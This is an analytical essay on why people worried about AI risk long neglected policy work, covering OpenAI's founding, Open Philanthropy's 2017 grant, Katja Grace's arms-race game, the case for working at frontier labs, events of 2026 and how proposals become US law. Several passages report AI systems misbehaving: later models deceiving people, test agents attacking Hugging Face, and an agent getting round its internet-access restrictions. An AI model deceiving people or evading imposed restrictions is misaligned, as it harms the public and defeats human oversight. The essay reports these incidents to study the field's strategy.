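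Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* contains the plan for the lab that Altman sent Musk a month later. *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman*, which includes names that other copies black out, shows that Altman wanted Dustin Moskovitz, later the main funder of AI safety, among the lab's five governors. The last item in the plan was a "regulation letter". Altman proposed to wait until the lab was going and then release the letter with a message like "now that we are doing this". Musk agreed to everything. Altman was therefore planning policy work and a lab at the same time, and he put the lab first. He seems to have thought that a call for regulation would carry more weight coming from someone with a lab.

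OpenAI launched in December 2015 with $1 billion in pledges, of which it expected to spend only a "tiny fraction" in the next few years (OpenAI, 2015). Its founders argued that nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive, and that when it did, the world would need a leading research institution willing to put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests. They also wanted AI distributed as broadly "as is possible safely", according to the copy of the announcement that Conn (2015) posted the same day in *OpenAI Announced*. OpenAI's page now has only "as possible".

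Altman argued for spreading AI widely because he thought many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor, much as the decent majority of people keeps villains in check. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open* objects that this assumes somebody can control a superhuman system. Altman did plan a safeguard, at least on paper. He told Musk in a November 2015 email, published by OpenAI, that the bylaws would require the board's consent before the lab released any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity.

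In 2017 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave OpenAI far more than it had given any other group working on AI risk. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) describes a grant of $10 million a year for three years and a board seat for its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with this larger proposal. It expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than from how OpenAI spent the money.

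Open Philanthropy's main argument for funding OpenAI was the influence a funder could gain. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. A funder close to OpenAI could make room for safety research, raise the subject's standing among AI researchers, and help shape policy discussions once such AI seemed near. Karnofsky planned to press OpenAI for intensive analysis of future policy problems. Open Philanthropy expected to reach governments partly through OpenAI.

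Open Philanthropy also gave a reason that gets less attention, which is that it was often reluctant to supply too large a share of any organisation's budget, and OpenAI had plenty of other money. That preference works against almost any new policy institution, because such an institution would depend on its first big donor for years. At the $300,000 a year that a policy employee might cost today, $30 million would have paid for 33 people for three years, nearly three times the staff of the cryptocurrency group that Ezra Klein remembered.

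People disagree about whether the grant sped up AI. Campos and Schiff report that one camp thinks it contributed substantially to OpenAI's success, while another thinks OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere. A commenter in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* takes the second view and recalls Altman's attitude as a friendly invitation to join in, with no pressure to close a deal. If that is right, the grant did little harm, but the seat may not have had to cost $30 million.

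Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, among them Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who was by then married to Karnofsky. Karnofsky gave up his OpenAI board seat, citing the conflict of interest. Anthropic presented itself as a safety and research company, and its first large investors came from the same community. Jaan Tallinn led a funding round in 2021, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led a $580 million round in 2022.

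Bankman-Fried was also becoming one of the largest donors to work on AI risk. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, his charitable fund could no longer honour all its grants, while the money invested in Anthropic stayed there. OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month. The field had lost a donor who could have paid for new policy institutions just as politicians began to take an interest, which makes it harder to infer anyone's motives from how resources were divided in the years that followed.

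### Why the field didn't try to slow AI down

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) examined the reasons people in AI safety had given her for not trying to slow AI progress. She found it odd that they were enthusiastic about tackling enormous technical problems but showed little interest in taking on political ones. She had no strong view on whether any particular attempt to slow AI was wise, but tentatively guessed that it was.

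The most commonly mentioned reason is the arms race, in which careful countries or companies slow down and reckless ones win. Grace tested this argument with a simple game between two sides. A side loses 1 unit by building. A side that builds alone takes 10 units from the other, unless the AI destroys everything, in which case both sides lose 10. The table shows the average payoff to one side, "you", at three probabilities of destruction.

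| Chance of destruction if anyone builds | Neither builds | Only you build | Only the other side builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |
| 100% | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |

Building is the better choice no matter what the other side does if there is no danger, and it is never the better choice if destruction is certain. At a 50% chance of destruction, the best choice is to do what the other side does, because building is better if they build (−6 against −10) and worse if they don't (−1 against 0).

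The switching points follow from the same numbers. If the chance of destruction is *p* and the other side holds back, building alone yields 9 − 20*p*, which is positive only when *p* is below 45%. If the other side builds, joining in yields −1 − 10*p*, which is better than −10 when *p* is below 90%.

Grace stresses that she made the numbers up and that extinction would be far worse than a loss of 10 units. If the loss is 100 units instead, building alone yields 9 − 110*p*, so it is worth doing only if the chance of destruction is below about 8%. The 90% threshold doesn't change, because once the other side builds, you face the same risk of extinction whether or not you join in. On these assumptions, the case for racing depends heavily on whether the other side would hold back, and Altman had already decided in 2015 that humanity wouldn't. The game also assumes that a second builder adds no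 danger, so joining in looks worse if racing leaves everyone less time for safety work.

In a more detailed model, Grace let each side divide its effort between safety and speed. In one version, the rival puts everything into speed, and your safety work is half as useful to them as to you. Your best choice is to put everything into safety, even though you then have no chance of winning, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than a chance of beating them.

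People also told her that worldwide restraint was impossible. She replied that countries often hold back valuable technologies without a treaty, and gave human cloning as an example. Others feared that a campaign to slow AI would turn friends at AI companies into enemies. She answered that many of those friends thought AI was dangerous too, and that people outside the AI safety community could do the campaigning.

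Her reply to the worry about ignorant regulators is less satisfying. She argued that clumsy rules usually slow things down, so anyone who wants AI slowed doesn't need clever ones. That may be true of a whole industry, but a clumsy American rule could mostly slow the American companies that obey it, which is the arms race problem again. The regulators' competence also matters a great deal to anyone who wants good testing or a working licence system. But if regulators are ignorant, that is a reason to fund institutions that can teach them, so the worry never justified neglecting policy altogether.

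### What happened when politicians took an interest

The rival explanations imply different things about what people and funders would do after governments began paying attention in 2023, and they suggest different remedies.

| Explanation | What we should see after 2023 | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| AI work is exciting and Washington is exile | Donors move money, but company staff mostly stay | Recruit people who like politics |
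| People thought governments would take no interest | People and money both move quickly | Little, since the mistake corrects itself |
| Early rules would backfire or feed a race | Believers stay out of campaigns to slow AI | Better-designed rules |
| Too few people have policy skills | Money arrives first and jobs stay open | Training |
| Pay and shares | Company staff stay, especially as shares rise | Higher policy salaries |

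Rob Wiblin's explanation, that people misjudged governments, fits the change in headcount. By McAleese's estimates, non-technical staff rose from 25% of the AI safety field in 2022 to 45% in 2025. Campos and Schiff also describe a large shift towards policy after ChatGPT, with Open Philanthropy rapidly increasing its grants. It is harder to tell whether the explanation fits the funding, because Coefficient has increased both its policy and its technical giving, and nobody has a reliable figure for policy's share before 2023 to compare with the present one.

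The correction also took time. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release, Klein said that his friends in AI risk could not tell him what they thought of Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's blueprint for an AI bill of rights, or of Ted Lieu, a congressman active on AI. They had not read Chuck Schumer's speech. When Klein asked Wiblin whose proposals in Congress he liked best, Wiblin said he wasn't following American policy closely enough to know. Wiblin lives in London, so his answer doesn't count much against him, but people who had only misjudged politics should have been catching up by then.

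People worried about AI risk also saw a role for governments early on. Altman called for regulation in 2015, and Open Philanthropy expected policy discussions to matter once transformative AI was close. They thought that policy could wait and that a leading AI company would be a good way into the conversation, which may have been a mistake. They were right that a leading company would have access to policymakers. Klein complained in 2023 that when President Biden wanted to understand AI, he talked to Altman and Demis Hassabis. But independent experts had no access comparable to the companies'.

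Klein's explanation accounts for people's choices better than donors' choices, since Moskovitz did not have to live in Washington to fund a think tank there. Still, the 2017 grant to OpenAI gives some support to the social side of his theory. Open Philanthropy listed the two organisations' shared home in San Francisco, and the friendships between their staff, as advantages of the partnership. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and lived in the same house as Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two OpenAI researchers who advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters. Open Philanthropy was right to disclose these ties, and they don't prove that the grant was a mistake, but they do show that this funder could get to know an AI lab much more easily than a congressional committee.

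Wiblin objected that he finds AI boring and works on it only because it matters. Klein said he didn't believe him. Grace is a better source because she works in the field and was describing her own colleagues. She said their less altruistic motives included curiosity about how minds work, hope that AI would arrive in time to extend their own lives, and discomfort with getting in the way of other people's projects. That discomfort would keep people out of policy even if all the AI labs were near policymakers in Washington.

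The fivefold growth in non-technical staff suggests that many newcomers don't mind policy work. If Klein is right, his theory applies mainly to people who were already building AI, and Coefficient was still trying to persuade founders to leave frontier companies in September 2026. Pay would explain equally well why such people stay. Looking at where people go when they leave can separate the two explanations. Someone who stayed for the money would have little reason to join any nonprofit, while someone who stayed for the ideas might take a pay cut to do related research. Christiano's decision to leave OpenAI and start the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, fits Klein's theory, but his decision to join the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024 fits Wiblin's.

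The best evidence for money as a motive comes from OpenAI's founders. Altman's first plan gave researchers shares in Y Combinator instead of the lab, so that their wealth would not depend on what they built. But in a September 2017 email reproduced by Internal Tech Emails, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Musk and Altman that they had let "the idea of financial return 2-3 years down the line" drive their decisions. Although their declared aim was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", they had failed to challenge Musk's demand for control because they thought their equity was good enough. They were negotiating about control of a company rather than choosing between AI and policy, but if shares could distort that decision, they could also distort a career choice.

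The incentive has grown since. Campos and Schiff say that the surge of investment after ChatGPT let companies offer extremely high wages and draw people away from nonprofits and universities. Company shares can also fund philanthropy, though little of it has gone to policy institutions so far. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports that most of the foundation's wealth is a 26% stake in OpenAI's business, not cash it can give away, and that one early round of $40.5 million went to groups working on civic engagement and workforce development.

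A shortage of policy skills explains some of the delay after 2023. Campos and Schiff describe a rush of requests to the few experts then available. The shortage explains the original neglect of policy less well. Klein pointed out that the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, which he considers one of the most effective nonprofits in Washington, probably has fewer than 200 staff. The field needed only dozens of capable people, and a funder that started training them in 2017 would have had them by 2023, so the shortage was partly a result of the earlier neglect.

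The fear that regulation would backfire was weaker than it looked, at least for part of the field. In December 2022, Grace described a near-taboo on talk of slowing AI. Within a few months, prominent researchers were signing the open letter calling for a pause. Others still believed in the race, and Campos and Schiff report a continuing fight over whether to speed AI up or slow it down. Klein advised people worried about AI to stop asking for a slowdown. He thought "we're going to slow you down" was a losing position, and that Congress was more likely to require products to meet some standard before release, even one hard enough to slow everyone down.

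### How other causes did it

Campos and Schiff point to how each problem was presented, which the other explanations don't cover. Early on, campaigners presented climate change and cruelty to animals as social problems, so voters, shoppers and protesters could all help. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, presented AI risk mainly as an unsolved technical problem, so the people who seemed useful were mathematicians and computer scientists, many of whom were also qualified to build AI. This helps explain why so much of the nonprofit money went to technical research, which neither company pay nor a dislike of Washington can explain.

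A broader movement might not have achieved more. Campos and Schiff don't compare what different movements achieved with their money. They think AI risk may most resemble other expert-led efforts, such as nuclear safety, but they say little about those. Klein warned that public attention often fails to produce laws, citing climate change. Climate campaigners can at least measure carbon dioxide, but AI safety funders can't easily tell whether a grant has made extinction less likely. They therefore rely on their own theories of the problem, which may persist for a long time because nobody can check them.

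Dependence on a few donors made this worse. A movement with many small donors would have suffered less from the fall of Bankman-Fried, and might have had more people to question the strategy. Klein also thought that effective altruists were uncomfortable criticising business models and wealthy people. Wiblin replied that many of them say openly that competition between companies could destroy the world. Campos and Schiff are closer to Klein, and warn that close ties to AI companies may have limited the field's core organisations in funding work against those companies.

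Henry Spira, an animal welfare campaigner with little money, showed that friends inside an industry can be useful to a campaign. According to Campos and Schiff, he ran hostile advertisements and demonstrations against companies such as Revlon and McDonald's while talking regularly to their employees, until the companies made the changes he wanted. The public pressure gave him something to bargain with in those conversations. Before 2023, people concerned about AI risk had close friends at the leading AI companies and, for a time, a seat on OpenAI's board, but they had built almost no outside means of putting pressure on the companies.

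## When building AI can be defended as reducing risk

Friends inside an AI company are useful only if they can change what the company does. Many people who worry about AI and work at such a company believe they can, and some have thought about it harder than Klein's remark about fun suggests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls the "haunting question" of whether to work in the field at all. He decided that the danger depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, so careful builders can reduce it.

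That may well be right about builders as a group, but it doesn't settle whether any one of them should take the job. Someone else might have made the same careful choices, and the rest of the work may bring the danger closer.

### The condition for a single job

A job at a frontier company lowers the risk of catastrophe, compared with leaving the job to somebody else, when

(1 − *r*) × *S* > (1 − *q*) × *A*

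- *S* is the safety contribution: how much the employee's work cuts the probability of catastrophe, through research, security or better decisions by the company.
- *A* is the acceleration: how much the same employee raises that probability by making powerful AI arrive sooner.
- *r* is the share of *S* that would happen anyway, because the company would hire someone else.
- *q* is the share of *A* that would happen anyway.

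If a replacement would do the same share of both, *r* equals *q* and the two brackets cancel. Replaceability then makes the job matter less, but it can't turn a harmful job into a good one. It affects whether the job is harmful or good only when the two shares differ. An engineer who takes a capabilities job to be a cautious voice is betting that somebody else would have written the same code (*q* close to 1) but that nobody else would have spoken up (*r* close to 0).

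80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) gives another reason to doubt the first half of that bet, besides the likelihood that a replacement would be worse at the job. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that these companies are short of talent, so an extra engineer adds to the total work done instead of displacing another engineer.

*A* depends on how much sooner AI arrives and on how much danger each lost month adds. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours thought one person would speed up AI only a tiny amount, since about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021. But most of them were not building frontier models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, puts the number of people directly pushing the frontier in the hundreds or low thousands. If there are 1,000, one more person adds six times as large a share as the adviser's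 figure implies.

The danger of a lost month, *A*, is harder to estimate. If companies hold back now while the world's stock of chips keeps growing, this "hardware overhang" could make later progress come in a rush, leaving less time to study models that resemble the dangerous ones. People who worry a great deal about an overhang may think *A* is close to zero or even negative, while those who think safety researchers need every month they can get will think it is large.

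The inequality only compares taking the job with leaving it to others. For the job to be better than a post at a policy institution, the left side must exceed the right by more than the same person would contribute in that post.

### Safety research needs frontier models

According to 80,000 Hours, researchers inside AI companies get stronger models, more computing power and better collaborators than they would outside. Its co-founder Benjamin Todd added on The Cognitive Revolution podcast (*Your Biggest Lever*, May 2026) that company staff can also put their findings into the product, and that a safety idea doesn't help much if nobody implements it. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, pointed out that bad behaviour can appear suddenly from one generation of models to the next. For example, some later models sometimes deceive people, which earlier ones did not do. A researcher with access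 only to last year's public model may discover such behaviour too late.

Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too simple to teach researchers much about alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models a gold mine for this research.

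This defence is stronger for some projects than for others. Todd noted that Redwood Research, which is outside the companies, helped to pioneer AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to misbehave. Labenz thought that researchers studying how models work internally could still learn a lot from public ones. *S* may be large for someone who needs an unreleased model, but it isn't large for everyone who would like one.

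Safety research can also raise *A*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, is widely considered an alignment technique, but it also made chatbots far more useful, which brought in money for the next generation of models. 80,000 Hours accepts this and still guesses that a lot of alignment research lowers risk overall. But *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no company has a workable plan for aligning AI that is smarter than people, and that one more researcher won't change the odds much. Researchers who find something important may also be under contract not to take it elsewhere.

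Working at the company doesn't guarantee access to its computing power either. OpenAI publicly promised 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team. Several senior safety staff left in spring 2024, reportedly because the team had not received that share, and OpenAI then dissolved the team.

A newer arrangement may weaken this defence. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that since mid-October 2026, six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, have had roughly the same access to new Claude models as Anthropic's employees. If this works, people can study unreleased models without joining the company. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the companies are doing good things here but have not delivered the full access they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect.

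### A careful company sets norms that others copy

Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top". He says candidates often choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. When they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always "become much more interested" in the practice. He says customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. Anthropic also publishes safety methods that others can use.

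There is some evidence that one AI developer's safety policies can influence those of others. In 2023 Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments to add safeguards as its models became more dangerous. 80,000 Hours thinks this policy influenced OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which followed within about a year.

Copying a document is easier than copying a practice, though. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53, California's frontier AI law, and kept its own policy alongside it. A company that cared less could write a framework that looks good and change little. He also suspects that people who want to work at Anthropic will praise whatever practices they think it wants to hear about, which gives rivals a false idea of what attracts recruits. He thinks the effects are usually good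 but has some reservations about the dynamic.

Mowshowitz's bigger objection is that other companies also copy the leader's speed. Amodei admits that a leading company can pull others upward with more force, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field", and he says the Race to the Top works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to lead. This is a good point, and a defender of leading would have to argue that the extra pull outweighs the extra acceleration. Amodei says Anthropic's record supports the strategy, but nobody has measured either effect.

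### Governments listen to those who build

80,000 Hours lists lobbying among the things a leading AI company can do better than others. It has the impression that AI companies were instrumental in the Biden administration's executive order on AI. In 2023, Klein also saw policymaking depend on the companies building AI, and disliked this.

Company policy staff have a conflict of interest, which 80,000 Hours acknowledges, because they help write rules for their own employer and its competitors. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raised this problem about Amodei's September essay, which called for the industry to slow down. Karpf objected that even if Amodei's concern was genuine, his company, Anthropic, was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic also backs its views with political donations. Brivael Le Pogam, a startup founder, complained that regulation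 aimed at frontier companies lets them write the rules and keep others out.

The reaction to that September essay is probably the best test so far of how much builders can get from governments. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported Amodei within days. That is about as united as this industry gets. President Trump rejected the proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to curb China's AI development.

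The companies did better with a smaller request. Later that month the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, backed steps similar to Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators. Builders can evidently get the government to listen and to back some measures that require little of it, but four of the most powerful people in AI failed on the request that mattered most.

Some lawmakers want to go further than the companies do, and no frontier company had to ask them to. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes.

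### If the careful abstain, the careless take over

Altman used this argument about Google in 2015, and Amodei uses it about authoritarian states, writing that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". According to Wiblin, Paul Christiano holds a more modest version, in that he would welcome a slowdown everywhere but doubts that slowing down in one place achieves much.

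This is a weaker defence of founding a company than it seems. OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept operating after former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, so the world gained a third serious competitor. By September 2026, Alberto judged that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier. An employee may fill a post that would otherwise go to someone else, but a founder creates thousands of new posts and raises the money to pay for them, so *q* is much lower. Even the adviser who considered one engineer's contribution so small said that the argument didn't apply to large labs or funders.

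Every company can make the same argument. Labenz summarised it as "somebody's gonna do this and we're better than the other guys", which leads each company to conclude that it has to win. He recalled an AI summit in India where everyone on stage joined hands except Altman and Amodei, who couldn't bring themselves to.

The argument is stronger as a reason for Anthropic to keep operating than as a reason to have founded it. If Anthropic shut down, many of its engineers and customers would go to rivals, and what may be the most cautious of the leading companies would be gone. Someone could reasonably regret that Anthropic was founded and still not want it to close.

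In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, Mowshowitz said the best case for speed is that the leading company should have as large a lead as possible, so that it has time to work on safety. No company seems to have such a lead. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of a news report, Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A company with a three-month lead would lose almost half of it by delaying its next model by six weeks.

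### In a fast takeoff, the decisions happen inside companies

Wiblin made this point in his first reply to Klein, who largely accepted that it holds if takeoff is fast. Wiblin said the important thing in that case would be "the policy and governance inside the AI lab", meaning who makes the decisions there and what information they have.

The scenario is harder to dismiss now than it was in 2023. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had been speeding up progress since roughly the summer. In the fastest scenario Todd plans for, companies automate AI research within one to four years of May 2026 and then make perhaps five years of progress in one year or less. He thinks a company could hide the start of this process for at least a couple of months. During that time, employees might be the only people in a position to object.

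Redwood Research has made a related case for having "ten people on the inside", even at a reckless company. A few determined employees could take the easiest safety measures that nobody else there would bother with, and raise the alarm if the situation got out of control. Todd thinks this is worth considering for very unusual people. Most people can't work for long at a company whose mission they reject, and he said that almost everyone at OpenAI who was especially worried about safety had quit over the years.

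Working at an AI company doesn't necessarily give someone a say in what it does. Klein predicted in July 2023 that if Altman announced that OpenAI had gone too far, he would soon lose his job. That autumn OpenAI's board fired Altman for a different reason, alleged dishonesty. Employees threatened to leave, Altman returned, and most of the directors who had fired him lost their seats. During the dispute he appeared willing to take the staff to Microsoft, where OpenAI's nonprofit mission would no longer have bound them. Employees can therefore decide who runs a frontier company, but the one time they did, they overruled the board that was responsible for restraining it.

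Policy work done before a fast takeoff can still be useful. Amodei wants Congress to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable new model can help build its successors. Such a law will constrain the decisions Wiblin had in mind if Congress passes it before the takeoff starts, but probably won't if it passes later.

### Which jobs pass

80,000 Hours sums up its advice as "it's complicated". It last revised the advice substantially in August 2024, after surveying experts who disagreed with each other. Todd gave the same answer in May 2026.

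Safety jobs are the easiest to defend. They include research on alignment and on how models could cause harm, as well as information security, which keeps thieves from copying a model. 80,000 Hours guesses that securing powerful systems is good regardless of how responsible the company is. These jobs are also hard to fill, so *r* may be fairly low.

The value of policy jobs depends more on the employer. Someone who designs a company's rules for releasing models contributes a great deal to safety if managers follow the rules, and almost nothing if managers drop them under pressure. Staff who advise governments can do useful work, though they face the conflict of interest already mentioned. 80,000 Hours considers communications jobs worse, because making a careless company look good does harm.

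Capabilities jobs have the largest *A*. Training bigger models on more data probably speeds up AI development the most. Fine-tuning finished models and building products has a smaller direct effect, though good products attract investment. Sales, fundraising and recruitment also count as capabilities work, since they mainly help the company grow. 80,000 Hours recommends avoiding all such jobs unless you trust the company's leaders and structures enough to "feel awesome" about it.

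Before the 2024 revision, Mowshowitz told Wiblin that the organisation's guidelines were very wrong. He thought it was reasonable to take a real safety job at a company doing legitimate safety work, but he called it "indefensible and insane" for anyone who shared his view of the danger to take a capabilities job at OpenAI or DeepMind to gain influence or career capital (skills, contacts and reputation). Wiblin replied that other advisers whose judgement he respected thought it insane *not* to take almost any job at one of the companies. Mowshowitz, who considers himself a moderate on this, allowed that people who had looked into Anthropic closely and were prepared to quit might reasonably work there.

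Mowshowitz disagrees with 80,000 Hours's revised advice less than his language suggests. Both approve of many safety jobs and warn people away from most capabilities jobs. They still differ over career capital, which 80,000 Hours considers a major benefit of jobs at AI companies for many people. Mowshowitz thinks three years in such a job very often changes people. 80,000 Hours shares some of this worry. It tells readers to keep friends outside the company and be ready to quit, and it warns that high pay makes leaving hard. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to make departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it.

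As of 2026, Mowshowitz probably has the stronger argument on this point. Todd says career capital matters less when the years of greatest impact are closer. Anyone who expects those years soon has little time to gain influence in a harmful job and then use it elsewhere.

The largest funder of 80,000 Hours is Coefficient Giving, which Karnofsky co-founded. 80,000 Hours discloses that his wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president and owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Its advice to avoid the vast majority of jobs at those companies seems to show little favouritism. Todd also comes close to Klein's suspicion when he says how convenient it is to conclude that the most impactful job is at a famous company that pays well. He suggests writing down in advance what would make you leave, and giving the list to a friend who will hold you to it.

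### The events of 2026

In February, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0, which dropped the pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. This is strong evidence for Klein's view that competition leaves these companies little room, since the company that had done most to establish the norm gave up its most demanding part because of its rivals. If American companies are only a few months apart, Anthropic may seldom have the lead it wants before pausing.

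In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Two months later Amodei used the same phrase for his own proposal and linked to the letter. He gives two other reasons for his change of mind, the acceleration since the summer and the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by a swarm of AI agents that OpenAI was testing. The letter may have given employees some influence by making it easier for him to speak, but it is hard to credit it with more. Employees would also have had less need to publish a letter if they could have got what they wanted in a meeting.

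OpenAI then announced in August that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access, as the Press Trust of India reported. These pauses count against the strongest version of Klein's claim, since companies in a close race did stop. They are much weaker evidence that worried employees cause companies to stop. The pauses followed alarming incidents, and OpenAI, which paused most, had by Todd's account lost nearly all of its most safety-minded staff.

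Amodei's September essay produced the clearest case of one company following another. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Anthropic does not deserve all of the credit, because Altman also said that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI in recent weeks, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. The companies agreed on inspection, which is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than delay. Musk endorsed the call to pace frontier AI development but said that research itself was unlikely to slow down.

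The best evidence for the insiders came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others would follow, including leaders of its capabilities work. Anthropic had also found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, which raises doubts about how secure it was before.

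Investors did not seem to mind the six-week delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, to $98.85, after falling below their initial price of $83 the week before. One morning's trading is very weak evidence, and the delay is far milder than the announcement that Klein thought would get Altman fired. Still, Anthropic's leaders evidently had some room to act and used it.

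Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one, except for safety work. Amodei thinks the law should require at least 60. Part of the difference may be that Anthropic is still trying the idea out. Diario TI notes that Amodei describes the company's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. But competition probably explains most of it. Freedom Bunker counted four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November, so at least one rival was not slowing down.

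Amodei says that self-regulation isn't enough, because a single company that refuses to comply could endanger the public. He wants Congress to require every frontier company to do what Anthropic can manage alone for only a few weeks. According to Punto Informatico, such a law is more likely to pass in the new Congress, with its Democratic majority, although Trump could still veto it.

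## What a policy institution needs before lawmakers rely on it

Anyone who wants a law like Amodei's waiting period has to find a member of Congress to take it up. The member's staff will then have practical questions, such as how to tell when a new model is much more capable than the last one. They will usually ask someone they already know.

### From a paper to a law

Drawing on his years of covering Congress, Klein told 80,000 Hours that on any issue "it's like seven people end up mattering". He said a few members become the ones their colleagues listen to, and those members rely on a small number of staff and outside analysts. He added that a policy sometimes exists only because a subcommittee chair has known a certain analyst for a very long time.

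An idea that becomes law in the United States usually goes through six steps:

1. Someone publishes a proposal in enough detail for other people to criticise it.
2. A congressional staffer who works on the issue reads it, or hears about it from the author.
3. When the member needs a position, the staffer suggests the proposal and calls the author with questions.
4. Lawyers in the House or Senate Office of the Legislative Counsel turn the idea into a bill, often by amending an existing law.
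5. A committee changes the text and votes on it, and party leaders find time for it on the floor or attach it to a larger bill that has to pass.
6. Congress provides money in a separate appropriations bill, and an agency hires people and writes the detailed rules.

Klein thought white papers could be worth the effort even though most proposals never get past the first step. A report may have only seven readers, he said, but five of them may be the staffers who have to work on the issue. His example was *Jump-Starting America*, a 2019 book by the economists Jonathan Gruber and Simon Johnson, which argued for public research spending in parts of the country that the technology boom had passed over. Klein understood that the book had mattered a good deal to the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, best known for subsidising semiconductor factories. The idea took about three years to get through the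 first five steps. At the sixth, Congress initially appropriated only $500 million, or 5%, of the $10 billion that the act had authorised for regional technology hubs.

Klein expected Congress to legislate on AI only after something went wrong, such as a huge scam or a power grid failure. Lawmakers would then turn to ideas already "on the shelf" from people they knew and trusted. He thought AI regulation was very unlikely to come straight from a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with people worried about AI, though he had seen good ideas from its posts end up in white papers.

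Political scientists call this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones borrowed from palaeontology in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). Congress can pay attention to only a few issues at a time, so in most areas a small circle of officials, companies and specialists runs policy and makes minor adjustments. Occasionally an event, or a new way of describing the issue, brings in outsiders. Other committees claim the subject, and policy changes quickly and substantially. Then a new circle forms and returns to minor adjustments, so mistakes made during the rush can last for years.

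For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on federal health and transport policy. He concluded that problems, proposals and politics develop largely independently of each other. A "policy window" opens when a problem becomes urgent or an election changes who is in charge, and it soon closes. People with a proposal ready can attach it to the problem while the window is open. They have often held the proposal for years, waiting for a problem it could solve.

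A policy window needs favourable politics as well as public alarm. Klein warned that a heated public fight can make legislation less likely, and that a special committee that draws little public attention might achieve more.

Donors get little influence from short grants because a policy group spends much of the grant period becoming known to lawmakers. If an opportunity to pass AI legislation has a 15% chance of arising in any year, a group with a three-year grant has a 39% chance of seeing at least one. But if the group takes two years to become known, it has only one useful year, and its chance falls to 15%. With ten years of funding and the same two-year start, the chance is 73%.

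### How much difference contacts and research make

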